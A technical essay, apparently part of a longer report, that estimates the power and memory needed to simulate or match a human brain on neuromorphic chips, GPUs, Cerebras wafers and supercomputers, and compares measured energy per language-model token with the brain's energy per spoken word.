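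DarwinWafer also occupies a whole wafer, but it consists of 64 separate chips bonded to a silicon base 300 millimetres across, whereas Cerebras leaves its chips uncut. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, measured 4.9 picojoules per event, but dividing 100 watts by the wafer's peak of 64 trillion events per second gives 1.6 picojoules. They may have measured the energy under a lighter load, where fewer events share the fixed power.

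SpiNNcloud Systems sells SpiNNaker2, which has no fixed neuron count because its cores are small programmable processors. A more complicated neuron or a busier network takes up more of each core. The chip's lower power figure, 390 milliwatts, is from a language-modelling test. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as energy-efficient as the original SpiNNaker.

IBM followed TrueNorth with NorthPole, which also keeps its memory beside its cores but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. It has no synaptic events in the sense used here, so it belongs with the AI accelerators. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Cerebras's wafers for that reason.

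No successor to Loihi 2 seems to have reached users in 2026. In October, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still described Loihi 2 as Intel's recent neuromorphic processor. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, and uses the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark. But he expects to spend 10 to 15 years on it, according to Peddie (2026) in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*.

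At 10^14 events per second, these energies correspond to 250 watts for TrueNorth, 160 to 490 watts for DarwinWafer and 680 watts for Hala Point. NVIDIA's Rubin facility needs 14 watts for 10^14 8-bit operations per second, but only for dense matrix multiplication. It would need 14 kilowatts to update all 10^14 synapses every millisecond, whether or not they receive a spike. Event-driven hardware therefore uses 20 to 90 times less power for a network that spikes as rarely as the brain, but much more power for a program that keeps its circuits busy. These figures assume that the whole network fits in memory.

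### Hala Point scaled up to a brain

Intel compares Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons with an owl's brain. At that size, 75 machines would hold the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Counting synapses gives a much larger number:

| System | 86 billion neurons | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 75 machines, 0.19 MW | 781 machines, 2.0 MW | 7,813 machines, 20 MW |
| DarwinWafer | 573 wafers, 0.06 MW | 15,625 wafers, 1.6 MW | 156,250 wafers, 16 MW |

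Hala Point has room for about 111 synapses per neuron, while the brain has at least 1,000. Even at the lowest estimate of the brain's synapse count, holding the synapses would take about ten times as many machines as holding the neurons alone. With 10^15 synapses, it would take a hundred times as many. DarwinWafer has room for only 43 synapses per neuron, so its shortfall is even larger.

The synapse count is the better basis because reducing the connections to a tenth would change the network. The 781 machines would be much faster than necessary, though. Together they could process 3×10^17 events per second, about 3,000 times the low event rate for the brain. They would draw less than their full 2 megawatts at such a light load, but still far more than 680 watts, because their 900,000 chips use power even when idle. At 1 watt per chip, the figure in the radio-telescope paper, they would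 draw 0.9 megawatts.

TrueNorth, which IBM has since retired, looks far better on this measure. About 390,000 of the chips would hold 10^14 synapses and draw 25 kilowatts, not counting circuit boards or cooling. IBM achieved this by keeping the chip simple. Each neuron can send its spikes to only one other core, and the chip limits the precision of the weights, the delays and the behaviour of the neurons. Fitting a brain's wiring to this pattern would require many extra neurons to relay the signals.

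Real brain wiring also fits fewer synapses on a chip than its rated capacity. Researchers have put a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips, although a single chip is rated for about 120 million synapses. They may have spread the network out for speed, but its irregular connections probably also used up memory. At the same density, a human brain would need about 21,000 Hala Points and 54 megawatts.

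Zhu and colleagues' mouse-brain simulation on DarwinWafer also left most of the hardware unused. Its 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses ran on 32 chips and took up about 16% of those chips' synapse capacity. With an average of 53 synapses per neuron, the model was much more sparsely connected than a real brain. The simulated activity linked the brain's regions in a pattern that correlated only moderately with the biological one, at 0.645, while a much smaller zebrafish model reached 0.896.

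### GPUs against SpiNNaker

Researchers compare machines directly by having them simulate the same piece of cortex. The standard model, published by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann in 2014, represents the tissue beneath 1 square millimetre of the cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The model neurons are simple. Incoming spikes raise or lower a voltage that drifts back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. Each neuron fires 3.2 times a second on average, so one second of activity involves about 960 million synaptic events.

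van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, used this model to compare the original SpiNNaker with NEST, a simulation program for ordinary processors. SpiNNaker was at a disadvantage. Its designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has more connections per neuron than they had expected. The researchers could put only 80 neurons on each core, and still had to run the machine 20 times slower than real time. The two systems used similar amounts of energy, between 4.4 and 5.9 microjoules per event, although later papers disagree about which system had which figure.

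Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, then ran the model on four NVIDIA GPUs. The firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons matched those from NEST about as closely as two NEST runs with different random numbers matched each other. The fastest of the four, a V100, took 22 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of activity. That was faster than NEST on a 12-node cluster and about nine times as fast as SpiNNaker.

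The GPUs also used less energy:

| GPU | Microjoules per event |
|---|---|
| Jetson TX2, a small 15-watt module | 0.30 |
| Tesla V100 | 0.47 (estimated) |
| Tesla K40c | 1.08 |
| GeForce 1050 Ti | 2.0 |

Knight and Nowotny measured three of the systems at the mains socket. They had no local V100, so they estimated its figure from the chip's own power readings and the workstation that held the K40c. The smallest GPU did best largely because it needed little other equipment. A workstation draws around 100 watts even when idle, and a single network switch in a cluster can draw more than 200. Part of the GPUs' advantage over NEST therefore came from fitting the model into one computer.

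The test was less conclusive about neuromorphic design, partly because SpiNNaker's chips had 130-nanometre features, compared with 12 for the V100. Other researchers had reported that SpiNNaker used 20 and 110 nanojoules per event on models that suited it better, a small fraction of the 5.9 microjoules it used here. But a machine that works well only with suitable models is less useful for simulating a brain whose details nobody knows. Loading the model also took SpiNNaker about 10 hours, whereas a GPU could generate the connections itself.

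### Replies and later records

Within a year, SpiNNaker's developers had improved its software. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes and colleagues, 2019) reports a run in real time on the same type of chip, after the researchers divided the work on synapses among the cores in a new way. The change made the machine 20 times as fast and cut its energy use by a factor of seven to ten, to 0.6 microjoules per event. This brought it close to the V100, despite its much older silicon.

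Other groups have since reduced the energy much further. Several used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The last column gives the energy for one simulated second of this small piece of cortex.

| Hardware | Speed against real time | Nanojoules per event | Joules per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (2018) | 20 times slower | 4,400–5,900 | 4,200–5,700 |
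| V100 GPU (2018) | about 2 times slower | 470 | 450 |
| SpiNNaker (2019) | equal | 600 | 580 |
| IBM INC-3000, hundreds of FPGAs (2022) | 4 times faster | 284–783 | 270–750 |
| RTX 4090 GPU (2023) | 3.7 times faster | 74 | 71 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs (2023) | 20 times faster | 48 | 46 |
| One Agilex 7 FPGA (2024) | 1.3 times faster | 21 | 20 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs (2026) | 22.7 times faster | 13 | 12.6 |

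The figures do not all cover the same equipment. The 13 nanojoules for the Graphcore chips exclude the host computer, while the 48 nanojoules for neuroAIx include external memory and circuit boards. Counting only part of the chip lowers the Agilex figure from 21 to 9 nanojoules. For the INC-3000, Senk and colleagues give 284 nanojoules and *NeuroRing* (2026) gives 783. Even with these differences, the figures show an improvement of more than a hundredfold since 2018.

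The IPU (intelligence processing unit) that holds the speed record is an AI accelerator, not a neuromorphic chip. It has 1,472 cores with 624 kilobytes of SRAM each. Schöfmann and colleagues divided the synapses among the cores so that each core looks up incoming spikes in its own memory. Their result suggests that for this model, nearby memory matters more than special circuits for spikes. The IPU also avoids a delay that occurs on GPUs, which have to start several small programs in every time step. Senk and colleagues estimate that this delay alone would keep Knight and Nowotny's GeNN software from running much more than ten times faster than real time.

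There is still a case for specialised hardware. Senk and colleagues found that SpiNNaker and the FPGAs were faster than ordinary processors and GPUs would have been if made with equally old manufacturing processes. They extrapolate that FPGA-style designs on newer processes could run 100 times faster than real time, at about 10 nanojoules per event. BrainScaleS, an analogue machine that gives every neuron its own physical circuit, already comes close to that energy, at 12 nanojoules per event, and runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. However, it can fit only a reduced version of the model, and the newer BrainScaleS-2 would need more than 2,000 chips for the full version.

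All these systems use far more energy per event than the peak ratings of neuromorphic chips. The IPUs use 13 nanojoules per event, about 1,900 times Hala Point's 6.8 picojoules. A peak rating applies when every circuit has synapses to process, but a typical thread on the IPUs has only 2.7 active synapses per time step. The busiest thread has at least five times as many, and the rest must wait for it. Neuromorphic chips that let each core run at its own pace might lose less time waiting, but a fair test would require running the same model on them.

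### From a piece of cortex to a brain

At 13 nanojoules per event, 10^14 events per second would take 1.3 megawatts, or 1.3 million joules for each simulated second, compared with the brain's 20 joules. Simulating a brain made entirely of this type of cortex would take 14 megawatts, because 86 billion neurons firing 3.2 times a second through 3,880 synapses each would produce about 10^15 events per second. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the model's firing rate, which is well above the 0.1 to 1 spike per second that Carlsmith uses for the brain.

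Senk and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules per event for biological tissue. By those figures, the IPUs use 17,000 to 690,000 times as much energy per event as a brain.

Multiplying a small simulation's energy in this way probably gives too low an answer. When Schöfmann and colleagues ran the model on eight IPUs instead of four, the extra communication slowed it from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. A whole brain would need over a million of these chips just to hold 10^14 synapses in the same format.

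Learning would also add to the energy used. The standard model's synapses never change strength, and simulators can exploit this. Senk and colleagues report that replacing the individual weights with averages leaves the benchmark's correlation measure unchanged, so a simulator can pass that test without storing each weight. Even simple learning, in which weights change according to the timing of spikes, made SpiNNaker about six times slower in the best case that Knight and Nowotny cite.

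Other tasks produce a different ranking of the chips. Yousefzadeh compares three chips running the same small, fully connected network. SpiNNaker2 used 7.1 microjoules per answer, SENECA 34 and the first Loihi 372. These figures can be compared without converting between kinds of operations because each chip did the same job. SpiNNaker2 used 52 times less energy than Loihi despite being made with an older manufacturing process, perhaps because its designers had added accelerator circuits to its processors. Neuromorphic chips can therefore differ in energy use as much from one another as from GPUs.

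### Simulations on supercomputers

The largest simulations have run on supercomputers and GPU clusters and used much more energy per simulated second. The power figures below for the two Japanese machines are roughly what they draw on the standard supercomputer benchmark, so the energy figures are estimates. The GPU cluster's power figure assumes 300 watts per GPU.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed against real time | Power | Energy per simulated second |
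|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times slower | 12.7 MW | 30 billion J |
| GPU cluster (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | slower | 4.2 MW | over 4 million J |
| Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 times slower | 30 MW | 1 billion J |

Researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and Germany's Jülich Research Centre ran the K computer simulation, using simple spiking neurons in a randomly connected network. One second of activity took about 40 minutes to simulate. The network had 2% of the brain's neurons and, by the lower count, a tenth of its synapses, yet each simulated second took 1.5 billion times the 20 joules that a whole brain uses in a second. Per neuron, that is about 100,000 times the energy that the four IPUs needed in 2026.

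The Fugaku simulation was much smaller but far more detailed. A team including the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled the cortex of a mouse, dividing each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage. Although Fugaku is newer and more efficient than the K computer, the greater detail raised energy use to about 110 joules per neuron for each simulated second, six times as much as in the K computer run.

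A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,012 GPUs to simulate a network with as many neurons as the human brain. But the network had only about 560 synapses per neuron, roughly half the lowest estimate for the brain. At the assumed 300 watts per GPU, running the simulation in real time would have taken 4.2 million joules per simulated second. It ran slower than real time, so it would have used more energy than that.

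Senk and colleagues chose the GPU nodes of JUPITER, Jülich's newest supercomputer, as the next target for the small cortical model. Larger models are further from running in real time. One, which has a version of the small model for each of 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex, already runs on both ordinary processors and GPUs, but far slower than real time.

Such models need so many processors in large part because their synapses take up so much memory. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, point out that even small mammals have trillions of synapses. At 32 bits each, these fill terabytes of memory, more than any desktop computer has. A simulator can instead regenerate each neuron's connections from a formula and a fixed random seed whenever the neuron fires. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic, for which GPUs have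 ample capacity. It works only if the synapses never change, so a network that learns still has to store the changes.

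## Power calculated from memory size and bandwidth

Storing a brain's synapses takes far more hardware than computing with them. NVIDIA's Rubin facility needs only 143 watts to do 8-bit arithmetic at the central rate, but a network with 100 trillion one-byte weights would fill about 350 Rubin GPUs, which draw 0.9 megawatts. Wafer-scale systems would need about 100 megawatts to hold the same network. If 6,000 copies of the network ran on one set of weights, the GPUs would draw about 143 watts per brain, but 6,000 different brains could not share weights.

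### How much a brain stores

A computer that runs a neural network has to store every weight and fetch it each time it is needed. A machine with enough arithmetic capacity can still fail to run the network because its memory is too small or too slow. Carlsmith assumes in his FLOP/s estimates that memory is large and fast enough.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, assuming 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each hold 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 levels of strength. That is 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes held by the accelerator with the most memory among the 170 in Olin-Ammentorp's survey.

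The estimate covers long-term storage but not short-lived electrical and chemical states or the wiring between neurons. To record which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to, a computer needs 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as for the synapse's strength. With 10^14 synapses, those addresses would add about 460 terabytes. Artificial networks mostly avoid storing addresses by connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so that a weight's position in the matrix shows which two units it joins. The 59-terabyte estimate therefore suits an artificial network with as many weights as the brain has synapses, but is too low for a copy of a particular brain.

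### The same network on three machines

An artificial network of 100 trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 terabytes. The number of machines needed to hold it is 100 terabytes divided by the memory of each machine.

| System | Memory | Power | Number needed | Total power | Time to read its whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 2.5 kW | 348 | 0.87 MW | 15 ms |
| CS-4 rack | 132 GB | 120–140 kW | 758 | 91–106 MW | 1 µs |
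| CS-1 | 18 GB | 20 kW | 5,556 | 111 MW | about 2 µs |

The GPU figure covers the whole facility, while the wafer figures probably omit much of the cooling. Xie and colleagues put the CS-4 rack at 125–135 kilowatts, which would narrow the CS-4 total to 95–102 megawatts.

The wafers have little memory per kilowatt because SRAM takes up so much space. One Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, and Xie and colleagues point out that one stack of HBM holds 36. Accelerators now commonly have eight stacks. Rubin has about 115 gigabytes of memory per kilowatt, and the CS-4 has about 1. The CS-1 had 0.9, so three later generations of wafer-scale systems have hardly changed the power needed to store a network of this size.

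In exchange, the wafers offer speed. ServeTheHome lists the CS-4 rack's memory bandwidth as 129.6 petabytes per second, enough to read all 132 gigabytes in about a microsecond. A Rubin GPU takes 15,000 times as long to read its own memory. But a brain-sized network needs little of this speed. If it uses every weight once per pass, with two operations per weight, a pass takes 2×10^14 operations. The central rate then amounts to five passes per second, or one every 200 milliseconds. The GPUs can finish a pass in 15 milliseconds if all 348 read their memories at once. Even if the 72 GPUs in each rack work together but the five racks take turns, a pass takes about 75 milliseconds.

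At the central rate, the size of the memory rather than its bandwidth determines how many GPUs the network needs. At the low rate, the network makes only one pass every two seconds. Bandwidth would matter more for a program that updated every synapse every millisecond. It would have to read 100 petabytes per second, which would take about 5,200 Rubin GPUs and 13 megawatts.

The wafers cannot use their full bandwidth on a single brain. Cerebras puts different layers of a large model on different wafers, so an input passes through them one after another. With 2,273 wafers in the chain, only one would be working at any moment. The 2-microsecond delay at each step would add up to only 4.5 milliseconds, but nearly all of the 100 megawatts would go to idle hardware. The GPUs would also be idle most of the time, using less than 0.02% of their arithmetic capacity at the central rate. Idle chips draw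 less than their maximum power, so the totals in the table are a better guide to the power supply a site would need than to its electricity bill.

### Batching

Operators of language models have a similar problem and solve it by batching: the GPU reads a weight once and uses it for many inputs. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ (mb + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of inputs in the batch, k is the energy to load the weights once, and m is the additional energy for each input. The formula equals m + k/b. With one input, the energy per token includes all of k. As the batch grows, k/b shrinks towards zero and the energy per token approaches m.

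All 12 language models measured on NVIDIA GPUs showed this trade-off. Small batches wasted energy on loading, but beyond a certain size, larger batches made each user wait longer without saving more energy.

For the 100-terabyte network, 348 Rubin GPUs drawing 870 kilowatts take 15 milliseconds to read the weights, so the energy for one read, k, is about 13,000 joules. This is an upper estimate because GPUs draw less than full power while waiting for memory. The energy for the arithmetic in one pass, m, is 29 joules at the facility's 8-bit rating of 7 teraflops per watt.

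| Inputs sharing each read | Joules per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13,100 |
| 10 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 160 |
| 456 | 57 |
| 6,000 | 31 |

At 456 inputs, loading and arithmetic use equal amounts of energy, so larger batches can save at most half of what remains.

The 348 GPUs are rated at 6.1×10^18 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, enough to run about 6,090 instances of the network at the central rate. Each instance is a running copy with its own inputs and activity. Dividing 870 kilowatts among the instances gives 143 watts each, the same as for the arithmetic alone. This assumes that the GPUs fetch the next weights while multiplying by the current ones, so loading takes no extra time.

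The wafers' SRAM is fast enough for each instance to fetch the weights separately, but many instances have to share the 758 racks to bring down the power per instance. At 94 dense 16-bit petaflops per rack, one eighth of the CS-4's sparse rating, the racks could run about 71,000 instances at 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts each. According to Xie and colleagues, a chain of wafers also needs at least one input in progress per wafer to keep them all busy.

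### Working memory for each instance

Each instance also needs its own memory for its current activity, as language models already do. Xie and colleagues calculate that about 20 Cerebras systems could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and handle inputs of up to a million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 systems and 1 megawatt, because the systems have to keep a record of every conversation in memory.

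For a brain-like network, the additional memory could be much larger than the weights. One byte for the state of each of 86 billion neurons comes to 86 gigabytes per instance, or more than 500 terabytes for 6,000 instances. A Rubin GPU can hold the neuron states of only about three instances, so each instance would need at least 750 watts, however many shared the weights. A CS-4 rack can hold the states of one or two, which makes the minimum about 80 to 90 kilowatts per instance. A less brain-like network that passes signals forward one layer at a time can discard most of its intermediate results and would come closer to 143 watts.

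### Copies of one brain and separate brains

Batching works because a language model applies the same weights to every user's input. Two people's brains differ in their connections and synaptic strengths, so a weight fetched for one would be useless for the other. Simulating 6,000 separate brains would need 6,000 sets of weights, 2.1 million Rubin GPUs and about 5.2 gigawatts.

Starting with identical copies would not help for long if each copy kept learning. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the brain has no separate phases of training and use, and can apply new information immediately. If 1% of an instance's weights changed as it learned, it would need 1 terabyte to store them, plus a record of where they belong. The changed weights alone would fill three and a half GPUs and require 8.7 kilowatts per instance. The operator could merge what the instances learned into one set of weights, but each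 would then acquire all the others' experience, and they would stop being separate individuals.

Instances can share weights for a while if they store recent events in their activity rather than in their weights, as a language model does when it keeps track of a conversation. The 143-watt figure therefore applies to many copies of one finished mind, each doing a different job, and the 0.9-megawatt figure applies to a single mind with its own weights.

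A brain that learned by current AI training methods would need even more memory, because training software stores several numbers for each weight, including records of recent changes. Cerebras' *Scaling Up and Out* estimates that 100 trillion trainable weights would need 1.6 petabytes, or 16 bytes per weight. That would fill the memory of 5,556 Rubin GPUs, which would draw 14 megawatts.

### Hotz's 16 megawatts and Cannell's 1 kilowatt

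Two well-known estimates for brain-sized networks on GPUs differ by a factor of 16,000, mostly because one of them assumes shared weights.

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, made the higher estimate in 2020. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, each with one 16-bit weight, and a maximum firing rate of 200 times per second. At one operation per synapse per firing, this gives 2×10^16 operations per second. He tripled this to allow for learning, because the backward pass, which calculates how to correct a network's weights, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

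Hotz then asked how quickly an A100 could supply the weights. NVIDIA rated the chip at 312 teraflops, but its memory delivered only 1.6 terabytes per second. At two bytes per weight, that allows about 0.8×10^12 operations per second, which he rounded up to 1 teraflop. At that rate, the computation would require 60,000 GPUs. He settled on 40,000, apparently because learning requires only one read and one write of each weight. At 400 watts each, the 40,000 GPUs would draw 16 megawatts. He put the price at $500 million, or $20 million if someone could build the hardware for the cost of its parts.

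The 200 terabytes of weights would fit on 5,000 A100s with 40 gigabytes each, which would draw 2 megawatts. The other 35,000 A100s are needed only to read every weight 200 times a second. Real neurons fire much less often on average, at 0.1 to 1 spike per second by Carlsmith's estimate, so a program that fetched weights only when a neuron fired would not need those extra GPUs. Newer hardware would reduce the power required under Hotz's assumptions, but not by much. About 4,200 Rubin GPUs could read and write 200 terabytes 200 times a second, at a facility power of 10 megawatts.

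Jacob Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt per copy, mentioned earlier alongside Byrnes's 200 kilowatts, assumes 2×10^14 synapses with about 5 bits each, or 125 terabytes. He judged that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a network of that size at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 agents at the same time. Together the GPUs would draw about 1 megawatt, or about 1 kilowatt per agent.

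The count of 1,000 GPUs is rounded and somewhat low, since 125 terabytes would fill about 1,560 GPUs even at 80 gigabytes each. The assumption that all 1,000 agents use the same weights matters more. If Cannell's GPUs ran just one agent, it would need the whole megawatt, which is only 16 times less than Hotz's figure. Sharing the weights therefore accounts for a factor of 1,000 in the difference in power per agent, and the remaining factor of 16 comes mainly from Hotz's high firing rate and his allowance for learning.

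Cannell also argued that an operator could not replace the 1,000 agents with one that thinks 1,000 times faster, because a single agent has to wait for the whole memory to be read at every step. The Rubin example supports this. Its GPUs could run 6,090 instances at the central rate, but they could speed up a single instance only about 13 times, because each pass takes at least 15 milliseconds. Part of the energy use is hard to avoid on any GPU. Cannell calculated that moving 10^15 bits across the 3 centimetres between memory and processor takes about 3,000 joules, which is 150 times what the brain uses in a second.

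### Streaming weights from outside the wafer

In 2021, Cerebras addressed the shortage of memory on its wafers by introducing MemoryX, an external store for weights with a capacity of up to 2.4 petabytes. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain scale chip can power AI models* (2021) reported that a CS-2 could use MemoryX to support models with 120 trillion weights. Cerebras described 100 trillion weights as human-brain scale and estimated that a model of that size would need about 2 petabytes.

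Lie (2023), one of Cerebras's founders, describes how this method, called weight streaming, works during training. MemoryX, the external store, sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer uses each weight as it arrives without storing it, and keeps only the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. On the way back through the network, the wafer sends out gradients, which show how each weight should change, and MemoryX updates the weights.

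A single CS-2 can therefore work on a brain-sized model using 23 kilowatts, not counting the power for MemoryX, but it would run too slowly. James (2021), Cerebras's chief architect for advanced technologies, gives MemoryX's bandwidth as 4 terabytes per second, so each pass through the 100-terabyte network would take 25 seconds instead of the 200 milliseconds that the central rate allows. The connection to the wafer can be slower still. A pass would take 11 minutes on a CS-3, which can take in 150 gigabytes per second, and almost two minutes on a CS-4 rack, which can take in 900 gigabytes per second.

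More racks would shorten the wait but remove the reason for streaming. Five passes per second require 500 terabytes per second, the combined connection bandwidth of 556 CS-4 racks. That is nearly three quarters of the 758 racks that could store all the weights permanently, and streaming would also require external memory.

Streaming works for training because the system can use each weight for a very large batch. To keep a CS-4 rack's arithmetic units busy, each one-byte weight would have to serve about 52,000 inputs. Training batches for large language models often contain millions of tokens, but a single brain supplies only one moment of experience at a time. The brain also has at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron, so leaving the weights in place and sending the neurons' signals to them moves less data. Cerebras does this when it runs trained models, and says in its announcement about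 Meta's Llama 4 models that its inference systems keep all the weights in SRAM on the wafer.

GPUs can stream weights over a shorter distance. Two Rubin racks hold 41 terabytes of HBM and, by NVIDIA's figures, up to 108 terabytes of slower memory attached to their CPUs, which together is enough for the 100-terabyte network. The racks would use about 360 kilowatts, less than half the power of 348 GPUs. Moving the 59 terabytes that do not fit in HBM would take at least half a second, which is too slow for the central rate but fast enough for the low one.

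### Using fewer weights at a time

Many recent language models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network routes each token to some of many specialised blocks, called experts. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion per token. A brain-sized network with the same proportion would read about 4 terabytes per pass instead of 100 and need proportionally less arithmetic.

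A mixture-of-experts model would still have to store all 100 terabytes, because the next token might need a different expert. It would therefore need the same number of GPUs, with the same maximum power. Sparse activation also makes batching harder. If each input uses about 4% of the weights, only one input in 24 uses a given weight. The batch would have to grow from 456 inputs to about 11,000 for arithmetic to use as much energy as loading the weights.

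VentureBeat reports that users of the CS-2 could choose how many of a model's weights to set to zero, which reduces the number of operations and the time a task takes. Leaving the zeros out of storage also saves memory, as long as the list of the remaining weights' positions takes up less space than the zeros did. But all 100 trillion weights must be stored if the network needs as many as the brain has synapses, and whether it does depends on how the brain works rather than on the hardware.

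### Using fewer bits per weight

Using fewer bits per weight reduces both the storage and the reading time. Xie and colleagues report that most large-scale inference is moving to four bits per weight, which would reduce the storage in the example to 50 terabytes. The table shows how the power changes with the number of bits per weight and the number of synapses.

| Weights | Storage | Rubin GPUs | CS-4 racks |
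|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 at 1 bit | 12.5 TB | 0.11 MW | 11–13 MW |
| 10^14 at 4 bits | 50 TB | 0.43 MW | 45–53 MW |
| 10^14 at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 0.51 MW | 54–63 MW |
| 10^14 at 8 bits | 100 TB | 0.87 MW | 91–106 MW |
| 10^15 at 4.7 bits | 590 TB | 5.1 MW | 540–630 MW |

At the extreme of one bit per weight, each weight can represent only two strengths, which may be enough for some synapses but not for most. Even at this precision, a GPU system that holds one brain would need a power supply of about 110 kilowatts, 5,500 times the brain's 20 watts. Learning may also require more bits than running a finished model, because a correction is lost if it is smaller than the gap between neighbouring values.

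Adding memory to the wafer would help Cerebras more than storing numbers in fewer bits. To match Rubin's memory per kilowatt, a CS-4 rack would need about 15 terabytes, more than 100 times what it holds now. Cerebras's plans for stacked DRAM may add less memory than the term suggests. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) interprets the CS-6 design as replacing some of the SRAM with DRAM to make room for more computing circuits.

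## Measured energy per word, per token and per trained model

Comparing the energy that a brain and a machine use to produce the same output avoids having to guess how fast the brain computes, as any estimate based on operations or bytes must. A GPU that serves hundreds of people at once uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy per word, even with the rest of the data centre included. It can use more than the brain when it serves one person at a time or has to answer each user very quickly.

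### Six joules per word

The figure of 6 joules per word for the brain is based on speech at 200 words per minute. To allow for slower and faster speakers, Olin-Ammentorp assumed a bell curve of rates between 100 and 300 words per minute, which gives 12 joules per word for the slowest and 4 for the fastest. At two tokens per word, a language model matches the 6-joule figure if it uses 3 joules per token. The 12 models in the comparison, running on H100 and B200 GPUs, used clearly less.

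Olin-Ammentorp checked the difference with a U-test, which ranks all the values to determine whether one group's tend to be lower. The result was p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand. The size of the gap is better evidence than the test, which adds little because it compares measured models with an assumed bell curve instead of measured people. The test also leaves out the uncertainty in the 20 watts and in the number of tokens per word.

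The measurements came from a University of Michigan project described in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent a server a large set of requests and waited until it was handling as many at once as its settings allowed. They then divided the energy the GPU used while it ran at that load by the number of tokens it generated. Using the GPU's rated power rather than its measured power would have overstated the energy by a factor of up to 4.1.

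*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements for 46 models. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, used 0.209 joules per token on a B200 handling 128 conversations at once, and 0.151 with 512. The lower figure equals 0.30 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's 6 joules.

These two results also give an estimate of how much batching a GPU needs to match the brain. In Olin-Ammentorp's formula, the energy per token is m + k/b, where b is the batch size. Both measurements fit if k is 9.9 joules and m is 0.13 joules. Serving a single user would then take about 10 joules per token, or 20 per word, and the GPU would match the brain with only four users. Two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, but this value of k is plausible because it is close to the energy needed to read the model's weights once. The 16-bit weights fill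 64 gigabytes, which a B200 can read in 8 milliseconds, using 8 joules at its full 1,000 watts.

Measurements of smaller models serving one request at a time also come out above the brain's figure:

| Model and hardware | Requests at once | Power counted | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, B200 | 512 | GPU | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 32B, B200 | 128 | GPU | 0.21 | 0.42 |
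| Human brain, speaking | 1 | Brain | – | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Jetson board | 1 | Whole board | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, H200 | 1 | GPU | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, H100 | 1 | GPU | 6.7 | 13.5 |

The Gemma result, from *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), is the closest match to a person talking. A small computer serving one user used 943 joules to interpret an image and produce an answer of 256 tokens, or about 128 words. A brain would use 768 joules to speak that many words. The Llama figures, from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test's answers were short and each request's fixed energy was divided among only a few tokens.

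In the same measurements, manufacturers' ratings closely predicted the median energy saving from a newer chip but overstated the saving from shorter number formats. The B200's 16-bit rating implies 36% less energy per operation than the H100's. When Chung and colleagues compared the two chips at equal response times, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token, although individual results ranged from 53% more to 82% less. Switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles the rated speed, but it reduced median energy by only 11% with batches of 65 to 256. With batches of 8 to 16, it raised energy use by 30%, partly because the GPU needed extra operations to convert numbers between formats.

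### What to charge to a spoken word

A speaker's brain would use most of its 20 watts even if the person stayed silent, since effortful tasks add only 5%, according to the review by Jamadar and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers estimated this mostly from the brain's glucose use and blood flow, because measuring the energy directly would be highly invasive.

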